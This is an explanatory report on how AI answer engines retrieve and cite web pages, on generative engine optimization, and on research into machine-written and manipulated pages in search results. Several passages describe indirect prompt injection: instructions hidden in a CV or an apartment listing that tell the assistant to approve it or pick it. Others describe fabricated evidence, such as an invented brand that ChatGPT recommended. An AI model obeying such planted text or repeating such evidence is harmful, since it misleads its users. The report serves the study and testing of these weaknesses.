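# Web content written for AI readers, and whether tests of future search environments must include it

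## How AI assistants read the web and who writes for them

Web content written for AI readers is text that people and companies publish so that an AI system will find it, cite it, treat it as true or follow its instructions. The practice developed around assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, which search the web and write an answer for the user. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. An answer engine is a search service in which the model reads retrieved pages and writes an answer, usually with citations. A search agent has more freedom because the model runs its own searches, opens pages and decides when to answer.

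People can judge a web page's source by its masthead, layout and adverts, but a model mostly gets a string of text. The user may see only the model's summary of that text.

### From a question to an answer

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question as a short keyword query and sends that to an outside search provider. After reviewing the first results, it may send narrower queries, such as one that names a single experimental drug. The user's rough location and saved memories can also affect the wording of these queries.

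Google calls this step query fan-out. In a guide for website owners announced in May, Google (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model searches in parallel for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. A page therefore has to match queries written by the model rather than the user. Tomek Rudzki of the analytics firm Peec AI analyzed 5 million such queries and found that ChatGPT issued 2.1 per prompt, Perplexity 1.4 and Grok 6.8 (cited in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining GEO*).

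A program called the ranker then orders the candidate pages, which determines which ones the model receives. Google's AI features use the same core ranking systems as its ordinary search and can draw only on pages in Google's index. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT weighs multiple factors and that nobody is guaranteed a place. A page has achieved placement when the model receives it.

Software then reduces the page to text. Some publishers now do this themselves and keep a second copy of each page in Markdown, a plain-text format with almost no layout code. The developer Vincent Schmalbach requested one health article from Time magazine's site several times, changing only the line that tells the server what software is making the request. Schmalbach (2026) reports in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* that the site sent 303,235 bytes when the line named a Chrome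 browser and 13,409 when it named Anthropic's crawler.

Finally, the model reads the retrieved pages and writes the answer. It may cite few of them. In a count that Rijo reports, ChatGPT cited 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages. The retrieved pages don't always determine the answer either. The consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan looked at 27 ChatGPT conversations in July 2026 and found that in 21 of them the first search query included a brand the user had not typed. Brands named in the model's own queries reached the answer 68.9% of the time, against 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the model often favours certain brands before it retrieves any pages. Placement therefore differs from endorsement, where the final answer recommends or asserts what whoever manipulated a page wanted.

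### One stream of text

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of the retrieved pages as one sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C, contrasts this with databases, which can keep commands and stored values apart so that a value never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer or a web page. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

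In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first full statement of the problem in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they noted, people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. Once a model retrieves web pages, an attacker with no access to it can leave instructions where someone else's search will pick them up. The researchers called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built.

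Much of Greshake and colleagues' paper concerns data theft and malware, but some of the threats it describes directly affect search. A model following injected instructions could summarise a document wrongly, hide particular sources or add undisclosed advertising to an answer. Greshake and colleagues also saw models run further searches to find evidence for an attacker's injected claim, and they expected attackers to use ordinary search-ranking tricks to get their pages retrieved. These were worked examples on models long since replaced, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work now.

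Developers have responded by training models to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's version, the Chain of Command, assigns each instruction a level of authority and gives text from web pages none by default. David C argues that this kind of training, like filters and markers around untrusted text, tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks developers can reduce the risk but may never eliminate it.

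### From search engine optimization to "marketing to the bots"

Site owners have long used search engine optimization (SEO), which means shaping a page so that it ranks higher in a list of links and gets more clicks. Answer engines often answer a question without the user clicking a link, so site owners want to be mentioned in the answer itself. Generative engine optimization (GEO), a term from a 2023 research paper, means editing or publishing content so that answer engines cite or mention it more.

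People disagree about whether GEO is a separate craft from SEO. In its guide, Google tells site owners that good SEO is still enough, and that they can ignore advice about creating special files for AI systems, splitting text into small chunks and rewriting for models. This guidance covers only Google's own search, and Google has an obvious interest in discouraging people from gaming its results. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian publisher Man of Many, agrees with Google and calls most of the GEO trade snake oil in *Marketing to the machines* (2026).

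Even so, there are buyers for prominence in AI answers. *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (Ponsford, 2026), a June 2026 report in the trade paper Press Gazette, describes news publishers marketing their standing with AI systems at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. Axios's chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, was telling partners that the site shows up so well in AI answers because crawlers often take only the top 30% of an article, and Axios puts the important things first. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said that about half a dozen brands had asked Time for help. He also described a planned data product that would never appear on the public web, which he called "just marketing to the bots".

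A related product, described in Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, went live on July 28. Mobian, an advertising technology firm, turns a brand's brief into a list of questions and answers. Once the client approves the list, Time inserts it into the Markdown copy of a page under a "sponsored content" label. Mobian then puts the same questions to AI search engines and tracks how visibly, favourably and accurately they describe the brand. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were the first buyers. Time lets in roughly 70 AI agents, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026).

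Schmalbach found the Ally text on a list page when he requested it as an AI crawler, but not in the version for people. Google's search crawler got the human version of the article he tested. API Evangelist (2026), a site about software interfaces, examined the ads separately and noticed that their questions are ones a customer would type into an assistant, such as which online banks charge no cash-machine fees, rather than ones a magazine reader would ask. Each answer names the advertiser first.

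Nobody has published figures showing that the ads change what assistants tell users. When the ads launched, Howard and Mobian's chief executive both said it was too early to know how AI search engines would treat them. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* reports that in August Perplexity confirmed it was keeping the ads out of its index and warned that publishers who run them risk a lower trust score. Howard rejects the claim that the ads are deceptive. He told The Media Copilot that a labelled block in a clean text file is the most transparent way to show a crawler an ad.

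### Four kinds of text

The pages an AI reader may encounter range from those that don't try to steer the model to those that give it instructions.

1. Ordinary synthetic text is machine-written text that nobody designed to deceive or steer the model that reads it. It can be dull or mistaken, and its publisher may still want it to rank well. Google's guide gives a fair picture of the genre with its imaginary page of seven tips for first-time homebuyers.
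2. Honest optimization presents true content in a form that AI systems find easy to retrieve and cite. A publisher might add sourced statistics, put the main point first as Axios does, or offer the same article as plain text.
3. Fabricated evidence consists of false claims, reviews, experts or sources that someone publishes so that an AI system will treat them as facts. It contains no instruction to the system. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.
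4. A planted instruction addresses the AI system and tells it what to do. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) imagines an apartment listing with hidden text that gets the assistant to pick that flat whatever the user asked for.

Adversarial content covers fabricated evidence and planted instructions when their author means to make an AI reader act against its user's interest.

Honest optimization is hard to separate from deception, and Time's adverts fall somewhere between the two. A company that generates a separate page for every variant of a query, mainly to influence Google's AI answers, breaks Google's spam policy even if each page is accurate and harmless on its own. Purcell would accept the same article in two formats, but would call a sales message that only machines see cloaking, the old trick of showing a search crawler something that visitors never get. The marketing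 consultant Robert Webster, whom Digiday quotes, suggests that a promotional claim can come out as neutral fact once the "sponsored" label is "left behind", even if nobody intends to deceive. If so, Howard's view of the page and Perplexity's view of the answer can both be right.

Early planted instructions were blunt commands, but they have since moved towards fabricated evidence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective recent ones as closer to social engineering, in which a plausible story makes the harmful request look routine. Detecting such a text is much like detecting a lie, and a filter often lacks the context to do it.

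### Testing a model against a web that does not exist yet

A model learns from text that its developer collected up to some date, but people then use it on a web that keeps changing. The change may be large. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, more than 75% of news executives in a Reuters Institute survey expected AI apps that act for their users to have a large or very large effect on publishers, whose main readers might then be bots. Anyone who wants to study how a model will behave on the future web can build a projected search environment, a test setting that resembles the web as it may be when people use the model, rather than as it was when the developer trained it.

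The easy way to build a test of future search environments is to generate a lot of ordinary synthetic text, mix it into the search results and see whether the answers get worse. Nobody has to write an attack. But it is unclear whether a test with only harmless synthetic text predicts how a deployed model will behave.

A test that includes only harmless clutter might still be adequate, for either of two reasons. First, adversarial content may matter little in practice. It does harm only if someone has published a manipulated page on the topic, the page makes it into the search results, and the model endorses what it reads. If any of these is rare enough, leaving such pages out makes the test only slightly worse. As late as November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale, though it expected them to try. Second, models that resist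 clutter better may also resist manipulation better, in which case the test would still identify the model that holds up better on a web full of manipulated pages.

The case against is that ordinary synthetic text is not written to influence the model, whereas an author who wants to change an assistant's answer can ask it a question, read the reply and revise the page until the reply changes. Mobian already sells tracking that covers the first half of this process. Testers can add any number of harmless pages and still miss a weakness that only a page revised in this way would expose. Collecting real pages does not solve the problem by itself either. A tester who saved Time's list pages through an ordinary browser in August 2026 would have missed the Ally Bank advert.

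## What ordinary AI-written text does to search results

A test that adds only harmless machine-written pages still reflects real conditions, because AI systems already write a good share of the web. Estimates of that share depend on what researchers count. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates from more than 5 million pages that nearly 25% contained some AI-generated text by August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) counts only pages with significant signs of AI authorship, which made up 10% of its sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted whole sites whose prose is mostly machine-written. These made up 20.9% of the sites they sampled from a public web archive for January to July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They consider this a lower bound because their free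 detection software misses text from the newest models.

Search results are a different sample from the web as a whole, but they still include plenty of AI text. It is rarest on the most central pages in the web's network of links, which might keep some of it out of results. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and for about two thirds of them the top 20 results included at least one mostly machine-written site. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated.

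In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) report a much higher figure for ChatGPT, with 42.7% of its references classified as AI-generated in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January. They work for Graphite, which advises companies on visibility in AI search. They count pages their detector labels "mixed" as AI-generated, and most of their questions are about the best product, business or place, which marketers focus on. For more general questions, the June figure was 27.5%.

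### Adding harmless pages one at a time

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested a share well above these levels. The three researchers, from the search company Naver, took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard dataset for testing search systems, and fetched ten real pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then wrote 20 new pages of ordinary content-farm text per question. For each page, it acted as an SEO specialist, merging a random selection of the ten real pages into one article and working in their distinctive keywords.

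The researchers added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds. After round *r*, synthetic pages therefore made up *r*/(10 + *r*) of the pool, or 33% at round 5, 50% at round 10 and 67% at round 20. Round 0 is the clean condition, the same test with nothing added. They tracked three contamination rates:

- pool contamination, the synthetic share of all the pages available for a question
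- exposure contamination, the synthetic share of the ten pages that the ranker passes on
- citation contamination, the synthetic share of the pages that the final answer cites

A ranker that chose pages at random would have an exposure rate equal to the pool rate, so any gap between the two reflects how the ranker selects pages. Yu and colleagues compared two rankers. BM25, a decades-old formula still in wide use, scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight. The other, GPT-5-nano, ranked pages by meaning. GPT-5-nano also wrote the answers, and a larger model, GPT-5-mini, graded them against the reference answers.

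| Round | Pool | BM25: exposure | BM25: citations | BM25: accuracy | Model ranker: exposure | Model ranker: citations | Model ranker: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

Under both rankers, synthetic pages made up a much larger share of the results than of the pages searched, but the accuracy of the answers barely changed. A score near 68% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so most of the change could be noise. Accuracy held up because the synthetic pages were more likely to contain the correct answer, which GPT-5-mini found in 67% of them and 52% of the real pages. This makes sense because a digest of several search results is more likely to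 contain the answer than any one of them.

Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" and warn of a collapse in source diversity. The worry is reasonable, because 20 digests of the same ten pages add no new source. But they measured only who wrote the pages, not how many different claims or viewpoints survived. Replacing four fifths of the results with synthetic text did not detectably reduce accuracy, so a test that measured only accuracy would have passed the system.

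### Why rankers pick machine-written pages

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had language models rewrite human passages without changing the meaning. They found that neural rankers, which compare numerical representations of the query and the page, tended to place the rewrites above the originals, and they called this effect source bias. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, repeatedly fed machine-written answers back into a document collection. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results and retrieval accuracy had dropped by about a fifth, although the final answers were as accurate as before.

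Later work traces the bias to training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) compared neural rankers before and after training on MS MARCO, a dataset of questions paired with passages that people marked as relevant. On a set of scientific claims, a ranker called Contriever initially put a correct human passage first for 27.7% of queries and a correct machine rewrite first for 22.7%. After the training, those figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Before this training, other rankers favored human passages on some datasets and machine rewrites on others.

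Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same split across 13 rankers and 14 datasets. The five rankers that had learned mainly from relevance labels favoured machine text on almost every dataset, and the other eight gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues think the labels cause this preference. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be smoother and slightly more specific than the rest of the collection, and so does machine text, so a ranker that learns to reward those surface features will also reward machine text.

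An earlier explanation, in *Perplexity Trap* (2025), was that rankers overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next word is easy to predict. Xion and Nejdl tested this on pairs of human and machine passages with the same meaning. The more predictable passage scored higher only about half the time, as it would by chance. Huang and colleagues did find a correlation between perplexity and score across 57.6 million query-document pairs, but it never exceeded 0.033 in size, so predictability alone can't account for much.

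None of this explains BM25's results in Yu and colleagues' experiment. BM25 is not trained on labelled examples, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that word-matching rankers show no consistent preference between human and machine text. Synthetic pages made up 81% of BM25's results, probably because GPT-5-nano had built them from pages that already ranked well and filled them with those pages' keywords.

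### When a model reads its own answers

Druck and Smith looked at a narrower kind of synthetic text. They call a page self-authored when a model produced it by expanding its own answer to a question into an article, and the same model then reads that article when it meets the question again. RAG in their title stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for writing answers from retrieved documents. They started from real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited, had a model answer each question ten times from those pages, turned some of the answers into articles and fed the articles into the next round. They ran this in three ways:

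- In Replace All, self-authored pages replace every source after the first round. It runs for 10 rounds.
- In Replace One, a self-authored page replaces one original source per round, for 20 rounds.
- In Search, the original pages stay in the pool, one self-authored page joins them each round, and a search tool picks the ten most relevant passages. It runs for up to 30 rounds.

Answers to a comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same items. Answers to an open question, such as how to improve one's personal branding, counted as collapsed when a model judged every sampled pair to be paraphrases. By these standards, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. On comparison questions, GPT-5.2 Chat's collapse rate rose from 2% or 3% at the start to 88.1% in both replacement versions and 77.2% in Search. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers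 ran only in Replace One, reached 80.0% and 91.7%.

Collapse set in quickly. After one self-authored page joined the sources, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% when every source was self-authored. When the model was asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, by the fifth round each streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One who had appeared in half of the original answers was now in every answer, and another whom the model had often named was gone. Nine separate runs of the question ended with different sets of names, so the model was settling on names that came up by chance in the early rounds rather than converging on a better-supported answer.

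The cause seems to be self-authorship rather than machine authorship in general. Early in Replace One, when both kinds of source were available, the model cited 38.9% of the self-authored pages it saw, against 9.4% of other AI-generated pages and 7.4% of human ones. Quality explains part of that gap, since an article that expands an answer to the exact question is bound to address it directly. When Druck and Smith kept only pages with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the figures were 38.2% for self-authored pages and 13.3% for the rest. In a regression that controlled for eight quality scores, self-authorship was associated with a citation rate 26 percentage points higher, while other AI authorship made no difference. The researchers can't tell whether the model favours its own style or agrees with its own conclusions.

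In a control run without self-authored pages, the answers did not collapse, even though roughly 40% of the original sources were AI-generated. The choice of model to write the filler pages therefore matters when building a projected search environment. Pages written by the model under test may influence it far more than pages written by another model, although Druck and Smith did not test a model on another model's pages. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to write the pages, rank them and answer from them, which may have raised the pages' citation rates.

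The simulations in *RAG Collapse* leave out much of what happens on the real web. No other new pages appear, and two of the three versions assume that the search tool finds the self-authored articles. The simulation also supplies what the models read, whereas a search agent would choose its own queries and pages. The measures concern variety, so they don't show whether the answers became less accurate. Druck and Smith do not claim that collapse is already happening. Axios asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the work for *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026), and both replied only that they keep improving their systems.

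### Misleading pages that hardly ranked

Yu and colleagues also tested fabricated evidence. For each question, GPT-5-nano wrote an engaging, clickbait-style draft, and a second step replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones. It did this without the ten real pages. The test otherwise stayed the same, with one misleading page added per round until these pages made up 67% of the pool.

The misleading pages did badly. Under BM25 they took 14% of the top-ten places at round 5, 24% at round 10 and 19% at round 20. The model ranker kept them below 0.1% throughout, and they never made up more than 0.5% of citations. Yu and colleagues conclude that rankers based on language models are resilient and that BM25 is dangerously exposed. They also report that answers suffered, because accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. That drop is hard to interpret because scores in this setup can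 move nearly two points with almost no misleading text in the results. Under the model ranker, accuracy dipped to 66.6% at round 5, when misleading pages held about 2 of the 10,000 places across all questions.

BM25's decline from 24% to 19% is also odd, because adding misleading pages could not reduce their number in the top ten if each page kept a fixed score. The scores must have shifted as the pool grew, perhaps because BM25 gives less weight to words that become common, but the paper does not explain why.

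The difference between the two arms must lie in the wording rather than in whether the text is true. BM25 counts words and cannot tell a right date from a wrong one, yet it gave the digests 81% of the places and the misleading pages 19%. The digests reused the language of pages that Google had already ranked at the top, while the misleading pages had no such source. Swapping out names may also have removed some of the query's words.

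The model ranker, GPT-5-nano, may know some of the answers, so it could have rejected misleading pages because they were false. But it could equally have rejected them because they were vague or off the point. Separating these explanations would require testing false pages built from the retrieved pages and their keywords, and accurate pages written without them. Yu and colleagues tested neither, so their results don't show how much protection comes from the ranker and how much from the misleading pages being poorly written.

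### How a weak adversary makes a system look safe

The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which a manipulation achieves its goal, is roughly the chance that a page is placed in the search results multiplied by the chance that the model endorses it once it is in view. When the chance of placement is close to zero, so is the success rate, however often the model endorses the pages it sees. If a model endorses half the false pages it reads and the ranker lets through one in a thousand, the test records one success in 2,000 attempts. If someone then learns to write pages that get through half the time, the same model fails in one case out of four.

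With the model ranker, the exposure rate at round 20 was 0.09%, or about nine misleading pages across 1,000 questions. With so few pages, the near-zero citations are very weak evidence of how GPT-5-nano treats false pages. The BM25 runs are more informative, because misleading pages filled roughly 1,900 places in the results at round 20 and GPT-5-nano still hardly ever cited them.

Even so, the pages were a mild test of its judgement. GPT-5-mini found the correct answer in 38% of them, so many weren't misleading on the point in question. The published procedure also doesn't make the 20 pages for a question agree on the same false answer, as pages from someone promoting a product or spreading a rumour presumably would. The scoring records only whether the answer was right, not whether the model repeated a particular falsehood.

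Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations section. They simulated generic optimization by a language model, not expert adversarial engineering, and they leave AI agents that deliberately try to manipulate rankings to future work. Other researchers have begun to simulate stronger adversaries. In Yu and colleagues' test, GPT-5-nano wrote every misleading page beforehand, without feedback on which ones the ranker rejected.

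## Writing pages so that AI answers cite them

Most people who try to influence AI answers have a real product or article and simply want answer engines to cite it. The advice sold to them as generative engine optimization (GEO) is mostly to edit their pages by adding statistics, a block of frequently asked questions, and a summary at the top. If these edits work, they will spread, and search agents will read a different selection of pages than they do now.

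### The 2023 experiment

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, coined the term and ran the first large test. They built a simple answer engine that passed the text of the top five Google results for a question to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model at the time, which wrote an answer with citations. For each of 1,000 test questions, they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model edit it in a specified way, and compared the answers from before and after the edit.

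A list of links comes with an obvious measure of success, the page's rank. An answer with citations does not, so they defined one. Their position-adjusted word count credits a page with the words in every sentence that cites it, and gives earlier sentences more weight because people are more likely to read them:

visibility of page *c* = [ Σ *w*(*s*) × e^(−*p*(*s*)/*n*) ] ÷ *W*

The sum runs over the sentences *s* that cite the page. For each sentence, *w*(*s*) is its word count, divided equally among the pages it cites, and *p*(*s*) is its position in the answer. The answer has *n* sentences and *W* words in total. The researchers then rescale the scores so that they add up to 100% for each answer.

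Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has 20 words and cites page A, the second has 20 words and cites both A and B, and the third has 30 words and cites C. If A and B split the second sentence's words equally, the plain word counts are 30 for A, 10 for B and 30 for C. The position weights for the three sentences are e^(−1/3) = 0.717, e^(−2/3) = 0.513 and e^(−1) = 0.368. A scores 20 × 0.717 + 10 × 0.513 = 19.5, B scores 10 × 0.513 = 5.1, and C scores 30 × 0.368 = 11.0. Dividing by *W* scales all three scores equally, so A has 54.6% of the visibility, B 14.4% and C 31.0%. If the model moved C's sentence to the front and kept the others in order, C's share would rise to 54.9% with no added words.

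With five pages to choose from, a random unedited page should get about a fifth of the visibility, and it did. Most of the nine edits raised that share:

| Edit | Visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
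| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Adopt an authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Add keywords from the query | 17.7% | −8% |

On Perplexity, adding quotations raised the score from 24.1% to 29.1%. When Aggarwal and colleagues edited all five pages at once, the pages ranked low by Google gained most. Citing sources raised the fifth-ranked page's visibility by 115% and lowered the first-ranked page's by 30%. They saw this as good news for small publishers.

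Some of these edits are close to dishonest. In one example from the paper, a page about robots and jobs gains an unsourced claim that robots' involvement increased by 70% over the last decade. A language model told to add statistics may well invent them, and a page with invented statistics is fabricated evidence. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which describes a later rewriting method, warns of this misuse and uses prompts that forbid invented quotations, sources and numbers.

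Another limit of the experiment is more important for search. The researchers fixed the five pages in advance and gave the model the edited page regardless of how the edit might have changed its rank, so they measured how a model uses a page it already has. On the web, the same edit could also move the page up the ranker's list or off it.

### Repeating the test on newer models

Adding a quotation makes a page longer, and the extra length alone might get it more words in the answer. Bajemon and Rochet (2026), in *Scoring Without the Engine*, controlled for this by comparing each edited page with the original page, padded to the same length with neutral filler. They tested quotations, statistics and cited sources on ten model families, including GPT-5.5, and none of the three raised visibility. Quotations changed it by −0.33 percentage points, statistics by −0.28 and cited sources by −0.79,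 whereas the 2023 scores imply gains of 7.9, 5.9 and 5.3 points. Only the decline for cited sources was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Bajemon and Rochet work for a GEO company and had built a content score around the 2023 gains, so the result went against their own product. However, they kept the five-page setup and inserted the new material by fixed rules, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues had a model rewrite the page. The 2023 gains evidently don't carry over to current models under these conditions, but a better edit might still work.

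Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, had already reached a similar conclusion using a different measure, how early the answer cites the page. Their benchmark has about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of its six subject areas involve answering questions, and three involve recommending products. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of edit and subject area produced a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendation. The most successful edit put a short structured summary at the top of the document. It moved retail products up an average of 0.36 places, but 61% of them did not move and 13% fell. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no edit produced a significant gain.

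Placing the unedited document first in the material that GPT-4o-mini read did far more than rewriting it. This moved retail products up by 2.77 places and pages answering general web questions up by 0.87. Puerto and colleagues conclude that conventional SEO still matters more than rewriting for the model. The comparison favors SEO unfairly, because any publisher can edit a page but most will never reach the top position. It still shows how much the order of the sources can matter.

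The researchers also applied the same edit to several documents at once. The average gain per edited document shrank as the number edited rose from one in ten to all ten, because a page can move up the list of citations only if another moves down.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the 2023 results to the measure used, since a model may write more about a page without citing it any sooner. That is possible, but they also interpret the 2023 position-adjusted scores as showing a general decline, even though the score for added quotations rose from 19.3% to 27.2%. The newer models and the extra length of the edited pages could also explain the difference.

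Presentation may still have a modest effect. *CITECHOICE* (2026) reports an experiment on recorded search-agent sessions that varied only the form of one source. A model produced two versions of similar length from the same text, one in plain prose and the other with headings and lists or tables. The estimated effect on citation was 4.55 percentage points.

### Making the edited page compete again

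In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put each edited page back into a collection of 171,003 web pages, where the search had to select it again before it could be used in an answer. BM25, a word-matching formula, picks 100 passages, a second program reorders them, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. For each of 2,700 questions, the researchers randomly chose a page that had reached GPT-5-mini, edited it without reference to the question and ran the search again.

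Before the edits, 58% of the chosen pages were in BM25's top 20 and the answers cited 50% of them. These figures fell to 53% and 47% on average across ten ways of editing the body text. Technical terms and unusual words were especially harmful to retrieval. For example, one rewrite replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines", a phrase few people search for.

Part of this decline comes from how Kim and colleagues chose the pages. Every page started among the ten that reached the model, so no edit could bring a page in, and even a harmless paraphrase would have pushed some out. The sample leaves out the pages just below the cutoff, which an edit could have moved into the ten.

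Editing only the structural fields (the title, description, headings and machine-readable markup) raised the share of pages in BM25's top 20 to 71%, but the share cited rose only to 52%. The first increase is partly due to the ranker, which the researchers set up to give each of these fields as much weight as a passage of body text. Their best method edits the structural fields for retrieval and the body for the model that writes the answer. With this method, 75% of pages reached the top 20 and 58% were cited.

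### FAQ blocks and Simpson's paradox

Publishers care about commercial engines, which are harder to experiment on. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) draws on 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations, collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days from June to September 2026. Most of the questions were about home internet in the United States, and a smaller set was about software for architecture, engineering and construction firms.

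In the home internet data, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. When Chen and Koudas compared pages only with others on the same website, those with FAQ blocks had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Summary boxes, author details and structured-data markup also looked useful in comparisons across websites, but had no significant effect in comparisons within the same website.

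This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter. The example below uses those two shares, with 100 pages in each quarter and invented citation counts.

| Websites | Pages with FAQ | Citations per page | Pages without FAQ | Citations per page |
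|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 43 | 29 | 57 | 30 |
| Obscure | 23 | 9 | 77 | 10 |
| Combined | 66 | 22.0 | 134 | 18.5 |

On both popular and less popular websites, a page with an FAQ block gets one fewer citation than a page without one. When the two groups are combined, pages with an FAQ block get 19% more citations, because 65% of them are on popular websites, compared with 43% of the other pages. The increase in the combined data therefore comes from the popularity of the websites rather than the FAQ block.

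Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, found the paradox in the opposite direction for page speed. They work for an agency that sells AI visibility, and they analyzed about two million citations from four engines. In the combined data, faster pages had fewer citations because big brands tend to have slow pages and many citations. The association largely disappeared within websites. They did find a slight positive association between FAQ sections and citations after adjusting for the website, so the two studies agree only that any benefit from FAQ sections is small.

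Comparing pages within a website would miss a benefit that comes from adopting a practice on every page, because a website with an FAQ block on every page, for example, contributes nothing to the estimate. Pages on the same website can also differ in ways that nobody measured.

A page's match to the questions people ask still predicted citations among pages on the same website. In the home internet data, a title that matched the questions one standard deviation more closely was associated with 14.1% more citations. The same increase in match for a page's best-matching paragraph was associated with 15.5% more. Moore and Dunne also found that match to the questions was the strongest predictor among the page features they tested.

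### How much depends on retrieval

Even so, page features explained very little of why some pages on a website get more citations than others. To look for other explanations, Chen and Koudas asked the engines the home internet questions again through their APIs. ChatGPT's API shows the model's search queries and the pages they return. All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited came from its search results. On average, it retrieved 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth.

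How often the search retrieved a page, and how often it put the page in the top five, explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT citations between pages of the same website. All the measured page properties together explained 2.8%. A page's text helps to get it retrieved, so these figures don't separate the effect of retrieval from that of content. Retrieval also comes just before citation, so it should predict citation better than anything earlier in the process. Still, the gap suggests that the features in the usual GEO advice capture little of what affects ranking.

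A good position on Google is not a reliable substitute either. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there. This complicates the case for conventional SEO, at least for ChatGPT.

Part of the advantage of a high rank comes from the order in which the model reads the sources. Chen and Koudas gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano the same eight sources in different orders. It cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was not more likely to cite a source that came first. Both are small, cheap models, so the effect may differ in the models that paying customers use.

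AI answers can also name brands that none of their cited pages mention. This happened in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that was not in the question.

### Citations that do not last

A publisher who wins citations this month may not keep them. Chen and Koudas split the 90 days into two-week windows and measured how much of the variation between a website's pages persisted from one window to another. Within a single window, 63% to 67% was repeatable. Ten weeks later, much less of the pattern remained:

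| Engine | Shared after two weeks | Shared after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers, so its figures rest on far fewer citations.

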